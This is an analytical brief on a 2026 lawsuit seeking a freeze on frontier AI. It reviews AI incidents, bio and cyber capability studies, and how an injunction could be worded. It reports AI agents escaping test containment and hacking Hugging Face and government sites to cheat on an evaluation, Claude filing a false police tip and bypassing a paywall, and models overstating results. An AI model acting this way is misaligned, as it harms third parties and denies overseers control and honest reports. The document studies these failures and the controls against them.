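A loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer fails to prevent or stop it, can be temporary or permanent. The plaintiffs most fear a permanent loss, after which nobody could correct the system or shut it down. Nobody has reported a permanent loss in 2026.

Misuse differs from loss of control because the AI does what its user wants. A criminal who directs an agent to break into a bank controls the agent, and the developer's failure is letting him use it that way.

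An ordinary software fault is also easier to stop. If a payroll program pays everybody twice, a programmer can end the double payments by correcting the faulty line. An agent that meets an obstacle may try a different route to the same goal, so closing one gap does not necessarily end the behaviour.

Loss of control is harder to distinguish from an agent merely overstepping its instructions. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user got the booking he had asked for, but by means he had not approved. Nothing suggests that anybody tried and failed to stop the assistant, so most people would call this overstepping. But its developer presumably did not intend this behavior either,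 so a loose definition could include it as a small loss of control. Any count of such events therefore depends heavily on the definition.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it had left off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It intended to keep the models off the internet, but on 8 July they gained access and began looking for answers to the test questions.

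They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a Modal customer's application running on that company's cloud platform. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They kept attacking because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answers. It did not, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part and called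 the attack unethical. Another noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO".

Two researchers from METR, an independent AI evaluator, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Redwood Research attributed about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them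 to the agents' conduct in the attack, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings.

The plaintiffs' figure of "hundreds" of agents is therefore accurate. The word "escaped" is also accurate if it means that the agents got out of an environment built to contain them, but it would mislead a judge who took it to mean that OpenAI could no longer switch them off. According to OpenAI, the agents were working from its own research systems, and it began stopping the test runs the day an alert led it to investigate.

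### The New Mexico library and the Australian health portal

Transluce, a nonprofit AI oversight laboratory, searched the public records of a web security service for traces of AI agents. It reported in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) that agents had tried to break into three providers of public data in May and June. The agents had been looking up statistics and turned to hacking when ordinary methods failed.

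One target was the University of New Mexico's digital library, on 25 and 26 May. Cable and colleagues called the attempts minor and found no sign that any had succeeded, though they could not rule out success by a route their records did not cover. They directly linked the other two attempts, but not this one, to a group of agents that OpenAI has acknowledged as its own. KUNM, a local public radio station, did attribute the library attempt to OpenAI in *FRI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege only that agents were "attempting to hack" the library, which the evidence supports.

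In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal for figures on the national health insurance scheme. The agent opened both "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and said it had notified Australian officials after discovering the activity. According to Сизов (2026), in *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти*, the agent also wrote files to an internal server, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said agents had tried to access four government websites and succeeded at one.

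Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The complaint correctly refers to "unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database", but readers could easily think this means medical files, when the portal held statistics.

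Transluce later found failed attempts by AI agents on a United States Department of Education database and on Canada's national archives. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), its paper on the findings, reports no case in these records of agents obtaining non-public information.

### The false police tip and Georgia's vote counts

The last two incidents involve Anthropic's Claude. In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that the tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The effect was small partly by luck, since a false tip in a murder inquiry could waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person.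 Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models, so the incident shows that even a modest model can do something its developer did not intend. That gives little support to a ban aimed only at models more capable than today's best.

The plaintiffs' source for the Georgia incident is a Reuters report of 25 October, headlined *Anthropic's Claude Accessed Georgia State Vote Count Data Behind Paywall*. In describing the incident, they do not allege that Claude changed a vote or saw how anyone had voted. States also publish vote counts. On these facts the direct loss would be an unpaid fee, although an agent that bypasses a paywall has still ignored a limit that the site's owner set.

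Anthropic had disclosed more serious cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the company searched its records of past tests and found that four models had reached the open internet. One uploaded a harmful software package to a public code library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake, so the models had not escaped.

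A mistaken connection made the attacks possible, but a follow-up experiment by Anthropic suggests that an honest misunderstanding does not fully explain them. Its researchers edited the record of one test to include stronger signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that its actions were more likely to do real harm, but attacked anyway.

### The claim of "thousands" of events

The plaintiffs also write that companies were reportedly investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of other autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. They give sources for their four smaller examples but none for this total.

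The published figures in the thousands mostly count individual requests, scans or posts rather than separate break-in attempts. Riley (2026), in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*, describes 16,000 requests to a single portal. Cable and colleagues released records of some 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, but many of the scans were just attempts to fetch a page. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, counts about 18,000 posts that agents left on a small German wiki run by volunteers. Many requests to the same site can be part of a single break-in attempt, and many of these agents were not trying to break in at all.

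The number of victims is a better measure of harm, and OpenAI's figure for it is lower. According to Сизов, the company said in September that it had contacted dozens of affected bodies, including governments and universities. The plaintiffs' total, in the thousands, could turn out to be right because the companies may know of many more events than they have published, but for now a figure in the dozens has much better support.

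### The companies' account and what they have changed

OpenAI and Anthropic can say that nearly all of this happened during training, testing or internal use, rather than in use by customers. Apart from the intrusion at Hugging Face, the known effects were small. In its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic called the impact of Claude's actions on real websites minimal. It had earlier said that Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in its cybersecurity tests, and that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use.

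The Transluce findings are evidence that agents also hack outside hacking tests. OpenAI's agents attacked public databases while looking up statistics, a task similar to what customers use agents for. But OpenAI was apparently still training or testing those agents, so the findings do not show that its released products behave the same way.

Both companies have changed their practices. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models during any training or testing in which they use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training, and it is isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to stop when a task is impossible. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also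 built a system, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. When it reviewed recent tests of unreleased models, it found no case of a model breaking out of its standard test environment to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find models exploiting configuration mistakes, without compromising any outside systems.

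### Late detection

The plaintiffs' best reply is that developers cannot stop an incident they have not noticed. The dates support this argument, although for some incidents only the disclosure date is public, and the company may have known earlier.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July |
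| New Mexico library | 25–26 May | Transluce published its findings on 23 September |
| Australian health portal | June | Albanese announced it on 23 September |
| Philadelphia police tip | July | Anthropic detected and reported it about two months later |
| Georgia vote data | No date in the complaint's account | Reuters reported it on 25 October |

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited people familiar with the investigation who said that Hugging Face had contained the attack, and the FBI knew about it, well before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI's own chronology is in some ways worse than the complaint's "days after". In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July,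 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

So OpenAI had the information and failed to act on it. This helps the plaintiffs show carelessness, but it weakens their claim that no method of control exists, because the attack on Hugging Face in July would probably not have happened if staff had stopped the tests on 27 June. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had questioned OpenAI about the incidents, blamed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", which are faults a company can correct. California's attorney general makes much the same criticism.

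Some evidence also suggests that the corrections came too late or were incomplete. OpenAI published its plan on 26 August, but Cable and colleagues found similar agent activity as recent as 16 September. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange that month. Neither finding is certain, but if OpenAI's agents were responsible, the company had still not contained them two months after it learned of the attack on Hugging Face.

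### Do the incidents show that no reliable method exists?

OpenAI responds that it had good controls but had not switched them on. It later ran its monitoring system on records of the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In another test, the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

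These results are encouraging but less conclusive than they look. OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, specifically to recognise the kind of behaviour involved, and an attack nobody has seen before is much harder to detect. Even with the hundredfold reduction, a very rare failure is likely to happen eventually if a company runs its agents hundreds of thousands of times a year.

Some controls were still on. OpenAI had tested the barrier between its agents and the internet and relied on it, but the agents got through by exploiting flaws nobody knew about. Cutting agents off from the internet, as Anthropic has now done in its tests, is a sound precaution, but it works only if the barrier holds. It is also of limited use for products, since many customers want agents because they can use the web. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI laboratories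 can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

Whether the plaintiffs are right therefore depends largely on what "reliable" means. If it means certain to work, they are right, but few safety measures in any industry would meet that standard. If it means good enough to make serious incidents rare, the events of 2026 show that the controls two companies were using were not reliable. Whether the new controls are good enough is still unknown, and the incidents provide very little evidence about the controls at Google, Meta and SpaceX.

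The companies' records since the summer would be better evidence than the incidents. They could show how often agents tried to get past a restriction, how many attempts the new systems blocked, and how quickly a person responded to the rest. If serious attempts kept getting through as models improved, that would support the plaintiffs' case for a freeze. If failures became rare even in more capable models, a judge would have good reason to order the controls instead. Outsiders cannot yet make that comparison. In August, Casar asked OpenAI for its logs of the July incidents, and in September he complained that the company had not released them.

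## The future harms the complaint alleges

The incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage, so the case for a freeze depends on the prospect of much worse harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. name AI-enabled bioweapons, AI-driven cyberattacks and a "runaway process" in which AI improves itself until people can't control or understand it. They write that the companies' warnings about these dangers are "supported by science and independent experts". Research from 2025 and 2026 provides evidence for some of the steps towards each disaster, but mostly the early ones.

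### Biological weapons

AI could contribute to a biological attack mainly by teaching the attacker. A person who wants to start an epidemic needs a dangerous pathogen, the laboratory skill to work with it and a way to release it. Few people have both the skill and the desire to do this, and the fear is that AI will teach the skill to people who already want to attack. History suggests that biological attacks are difficult even for people with training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its earlier attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths.

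Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI helps beginners, and got very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

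*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI or with the internet alone on tasks that resemble the stages of laboratory work with viruses. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Active Site's pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

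The evidence suggests that AI passes on knowledge much better than manual skill. This may no longer be true, because the volunteers in Active Site's trial used models from mid-2025 and today's are far more capable. The trial also left out trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

The companies' own ratings, published in the safety reports that accompany new models (called system cards or model cards), are more cautious than the laboratory results. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under safeguards meant for models that might substantially help someone with basic training obtain a biological weapon. Anthropic had adopted these safeguards in May 2025, when it could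 no longer rule out that a model could give that much help. Google reported in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from early 2026, that the model had not reached the company's threshold for serious help.

The nonprofits can cite the OpenAI and Anthropic ratings to show that the danger is more than science fiction. But a company can be unable to rule out a capability without having found that its model has it, and both ratings led to extra safeguards, which the companies would offer as the alternative to a freeze. If current models give beginners little practical help in the laboratory, most of the bioweapon danger comes from models that nobody has built yet. A freeze would stop those models, so in that respect the threat suits the nonprofits' request.

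### Cyberattacks

AI needs fewer intermediate steps to cause a damaging cyberattack, because everything happens on computers. The attacker has to find a weakness, get in, move from one machine to others, and then steal, alter or destroy something. A criminal can direct an AI agent to do all this. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can also do much of it without being asked.

Some of the best evidence appeared after the nonprofits sued. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one did not. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security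 Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models working without human help.

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
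| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. No model had completed the institute's earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company until April.

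In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private security firm Irregular reports a similar jump in tests it carried out with OpenAI on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 (15%).

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, without human help, when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute said its results support the rating for both Astra models. OpenAI's admission is useful to the nonprofits because others can test the rating against its definition.

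The test had important limits. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result does not mean anyone with the public version could break into a real company. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got through. The institute has not yet run the test on other companies' models, so the result does not show what the latest systems from Google, Meta or SpaceX can do.

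Real-world attacks have been more ordinary. On 24 November 2026, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

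The NCSC's finding is the best reason to doubt that a cyber catastrophe is close. If known precautions stop nearly all AI-assisted attacks, the first remedy is for organisations to take them. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does. But many hospitals and water companies are less well protected than the institute's simulated network, and an attacker who can try every target with little effort needs only a few that have neglected their security. A week after its finding, the NCSC responded to the institute's results by telling organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

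The evidence on cyberattacks supports the nonprofits' claim of a present harm, but the freeze is poorly suited to addressing it. Criminals who rely on cheap open models don't need anything more capable than what was available on 12 November, and OpenAI was already offering GPT-6 Astra before then. The nonprofits could answer that open models tend to trail the frontier by some months, so stopping the leading developers would slow everyone behind them. That is plausible for the next generation of models, but a freeze would not stop open models from catching up with GPT-6.2 Astra.

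### AI that speeds up AI research

The third alleged threat has the longest causal chain. AI helps researchers build a better model sooner, the better model gives them more help, and the cycle gets faster. Eventually the cycle runs without people, which is full recursive self-improvement. The resulting systems become far more capable than any person, people can no longer check what the systems are doing, and control passes to systems whose goals may differ from those their developers intended. Most of the recent evidence concerns the first two steps.

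The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

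METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based the public part of its case on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speed-up.

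The estimate varies with how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered it to 1.4. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

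### How far the acceleration could go

A doubling of progress may understate how much AI is helping. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, did not work on METR's assessment but analysed the public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She notes that models improve through both better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, triple their old rate.

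Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output with the same computing power would take nine times as much labour. Her own estimate was four to nine times, which she raised to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find as the easiest are used up. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve.

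Cotra wrote that if the speed-up feeds on itself, a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation could fail because experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is, and because gains on well-specified tasks may not carry over to the rest of the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of possible bottlenecks, so the public cannot check METR's judgement.

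### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had set a threshold for this situation. Under its safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, AI counts as dramatically accelerating progress if the company observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation of the research is plausibly the cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below twofold and it conceded that the gain might plausibly have exceeded twofold. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private indicators. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently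 meet" the threshold. In its amended share filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The plaintiffs took their sentence about insurance from the same amended filing. The statement about the threshold would help them more, because it supports their claim that the companies say they are rapidly approaching self-improving AI. It is still not an admission that people are losing control of the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

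In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's evidence about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was inadequate. Among other faults, the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed, for other reasons, that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

All of this evidence is about one defendant. The forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. It estimated a roughly 30% chance that Google would report crossing one by late 2027. OpenAI says it is building an automated AI researcher. Nobody has published an outside assessment of Meta or SpaceX comparable to METR's.

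### Where AI researchers still fall short

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could make a discovery of their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, which was based on a training technique that people had recently invented. The technique has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models being tested had never seen the paper that introduced it. They had to find something that improved performance as much as the technique did, and they could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

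GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch then tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the human method. That exposure makes their scores hard to interpret as evidence of original thinking.

A July study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), found the same gap. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests mislead people about self-improvement because they use narrow tasks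 with easily checked results.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because an AI system can save researchers a lot of time without good ideas of its own, by writing their code, running their experiments and tuning whatever they can measure. For example, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Participants had a single number to improve, whereas Epoch's models had to come up with a new idea first.

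Even the newest models fall short in ordinary work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own office. This is evidence against the view that a fully automated laboratory is months away, but it is limited because the companies have stronger unreleased models and can run them with far more computing power than Epoch can. METR's researchers also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

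The biggest gap in the plaintiffs' argument is the later step from faster research to a permanent loss of control. Faster research would make that outcome likely only if safety work fell behind, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI has reported that more capable models are harder to supervise. But it also reported, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, that this model was better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security limits and staying within its instructions. If that comparison is right, the plaintiffs' claim that the risks "will only rise" with capability is not true of every kind of risk.

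### Possible, probable and imminent harm

A harm is possible if a believable series of causes leads to it and nobody has shown that one of the steps cannot happen. It is probable if it is more likely than not to happen within a stated period, and imminent if it is about to happen. California courts generally require at least a probable harm before granting an injunction.

| Alleged harm | Possible? | Probable? | Imminent? |
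|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with mass deaths | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Ordinary cybercrime with AI's help | Yes | Yes | Already happening |
| Catastrophic cyberattack | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| AI research that needs no people | Yes | Arguably, within a few years | Not shown |
| Permanent loss of control | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

A harm listed as "not shown" may still be likely, because nobody has a good way to estimate how often a would-be poisoner has access to a laboratory, or how a system more intelligent than its makers would behave. The catastrophic cyberattack is probably closest to the next column, since the AI Security Institute has demonstrated the technical part and the rest depends on the attacker's motives, the model's safeguards and the target's defences.

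The evidence that fully automated research is probable consists of METR's measurements and forecasts by people inside the companies, such as Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% or greater chance by the end of 2028. Epoch's results are a good reason to doubt those forecasts. A judge who accepted the forecasts would not have to conclude that a permanent loss of control was also probable. If fully automated research had a 60% chance of happening and led to a permanent loss of control half the time, the chance of that loss would be 30%, which is less than even.

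Of these threats, a halt to more capable systems would most directly affect self-improvement. The public also knows the least about this threat, because Anthropic holds the evidence that persuaded METR. If the case gets that far, a judge could order the company to hand over the redacted measurements under a confidentiality order, and they might move the estimate for automated research in either direction.

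## The injunction requested and the meaning of "more capable"

A judge who accepted the nonprofits' evidence would still have to turn it into an order that engineers could follow. The nonprofits want two orders, which EconoTimes and Hetzscholdt describe in nearly the same terms:

1. **The freeze.** No company may develop or deploy AI systems more capable than the most capable ones it had on 12 November 2026.
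2. **The research ban.** No company may use AI systems to "autonomously conduct or direct" research and development of more capable systems.

The freeze and the research ban overlap, since a company that obeyed the freeze could not build the systems that the banned research is meant to produce. The judge could grant the research ban without the freeze, and the ban would matter most in that case. It would also cover early work, done before there was any system to measure.

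### How long the orders would last

Neither account mentions an end date or a condition for lifting the orders, although Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) described the groups as urging a freeze until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place. Under section 3424 of California's Civil Code, a court may change or lift a permanent injunction if the facts or the law have materially changed, or if justice requires it. But the company would have to ask, and it would not know in advance what proof of safety the judge would accept.

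None of the press accounts mentions a request for a preliminary injunction, which would need a motion supported by evidence. Whether the nonprofits requested one is unusually important because they tied the freeze to a fixed date, 12 November 2026. If the case takes two years to reach judgment and the companies release new systems throughout, an order measured from that date would bar them from deploying any of those systems, and they would have to withdraw products that customers had relied on for months. The judge could avoid this by moving the baseline to the date of judgment, but the freeze would then permit everything the companies had built in the meantime.

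### Hard cases for "more capable"

Researchers have no agreed measure of capability. They test models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scored answers, and often combine the results into a single figure. That works well enough when a new model beats the old one at everything, but many new models improve at only some tasks.

Some new models are cheaper rather than better. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. If GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best system on the filing date, OpenAI could release Sol under an injunction that compared scores. But anyone with a fixed budget could run Sol more than six times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If each attempt at a break-in had an independent 10%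 chance of success, six attempts would have a 47% chance of at least one success. Speed raises the same problem. In the British test on a simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra had the same success rate as GPT-6 Astra but typically needed little more than a third of the time.

A model can also improve at mathematics and get worse at writing. Suppose the old model scores 60 in mathematics and 80 in writing, and the new one scores 90 and 60. If the two subjects count equally, the new model has the higher average, 75 to 70. If writing counts double, the old model leads 73 to 70, so whoever sets the weights would decide whether the new model was legal.

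A company might break the freeze without training anything. Both orders, as reported, refer to AI systems, which include the software around the model. If a company gave its November model a better web browser, a longer memory or ten times as much computing time for each answer, the system might solve problems it could not solve before. Read literally, the freeze would forbid many routine software updates. If the judge counted only the model, companies could still make large gains by improving the tools. Customers also build their own tools, so systems that use a frozen model could keep improving even if the company changed nothing.

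The baseline is also uncertain, because companies keep some of their strongest models unreleased, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. If unreleased models count towards the baseline, a company could release a much stronger system than any the public had used and still obey the freeze. If they don't count, the company would have to stop work on models it already had. A model that was halfway through training on 12 November is especially hard to classify, because it was far less capable that day than it would have been once trained.

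A judge could define "more capable" in at least four ways, with very different results.

| Meaning of "more capable" | Same overall score at 15% of the cost | Better at mathematics, worse at writing | Old model with better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at any task | Barred if it beats the old model anywhere | Barred | Barred if it helps with any task |
| Higher average score | Allowed | Depends on the weights | Barred if the score rises |
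| Better at dangerous tasks, such as hacking | Depends on whether cost counts | Allowed unless the mathematics helps an attacker | Depends on the tools |
| Trained with more computation | Allowed if training took no more | Allowed if training took no more | Allowed |

A definition based on dangerous tasks would fit the alleged harm best. It would let companies improve translation or tutoring but stop them from making models better at hacking. Useful and dangerous skills overlap, however, because a model that is good at repairing software is usually good at finding flaws in it.

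Computation is the easiest measure to check. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses it in a model bill on developers' liability, which covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. A company knows roughly how much computation a training run will need before it starts, but learns exactly what the model can do only afterwards. An order could forbid any run that uses more computation than the company's largest before 12 November. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computation, so a limit on computation alone would probably allow much of the progress the nonprofits want to stop.

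The word "developing" is also a problem. The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* counts designing, training, fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model) and applying safeguards as development. By that definition, a company with a stronger model in its laboratory could not work on making it safer. Even safety work on November's systems could break the order, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably also tends to make it more useful. The nonprofits could propose an exception for safety research, but companies would then have a reason to call much of their research safety research.

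### How much human direction takes research outside the ban

The scope of the research ban depends on the meaning of "autonomously". A researcher who designs an experiment and asks an AI model to write the code is clearly directing the work. No person is directing the work if AI agents choose the question, run the experiments and train the next model unattended. Current research at the leading companies falls between these extremes. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, for example, but the research is not autonomous if people decide what to build.

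Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models is harder to classify. Claude agents conducted the research, but a judge would have to decide whether people had directed it enough by choosing the problem and the scoring method. The purpose would also matter, because the ban covers only research into more capable systems. Anthropic was studying safety, but a better way of supervising strong models could also help a company train them.

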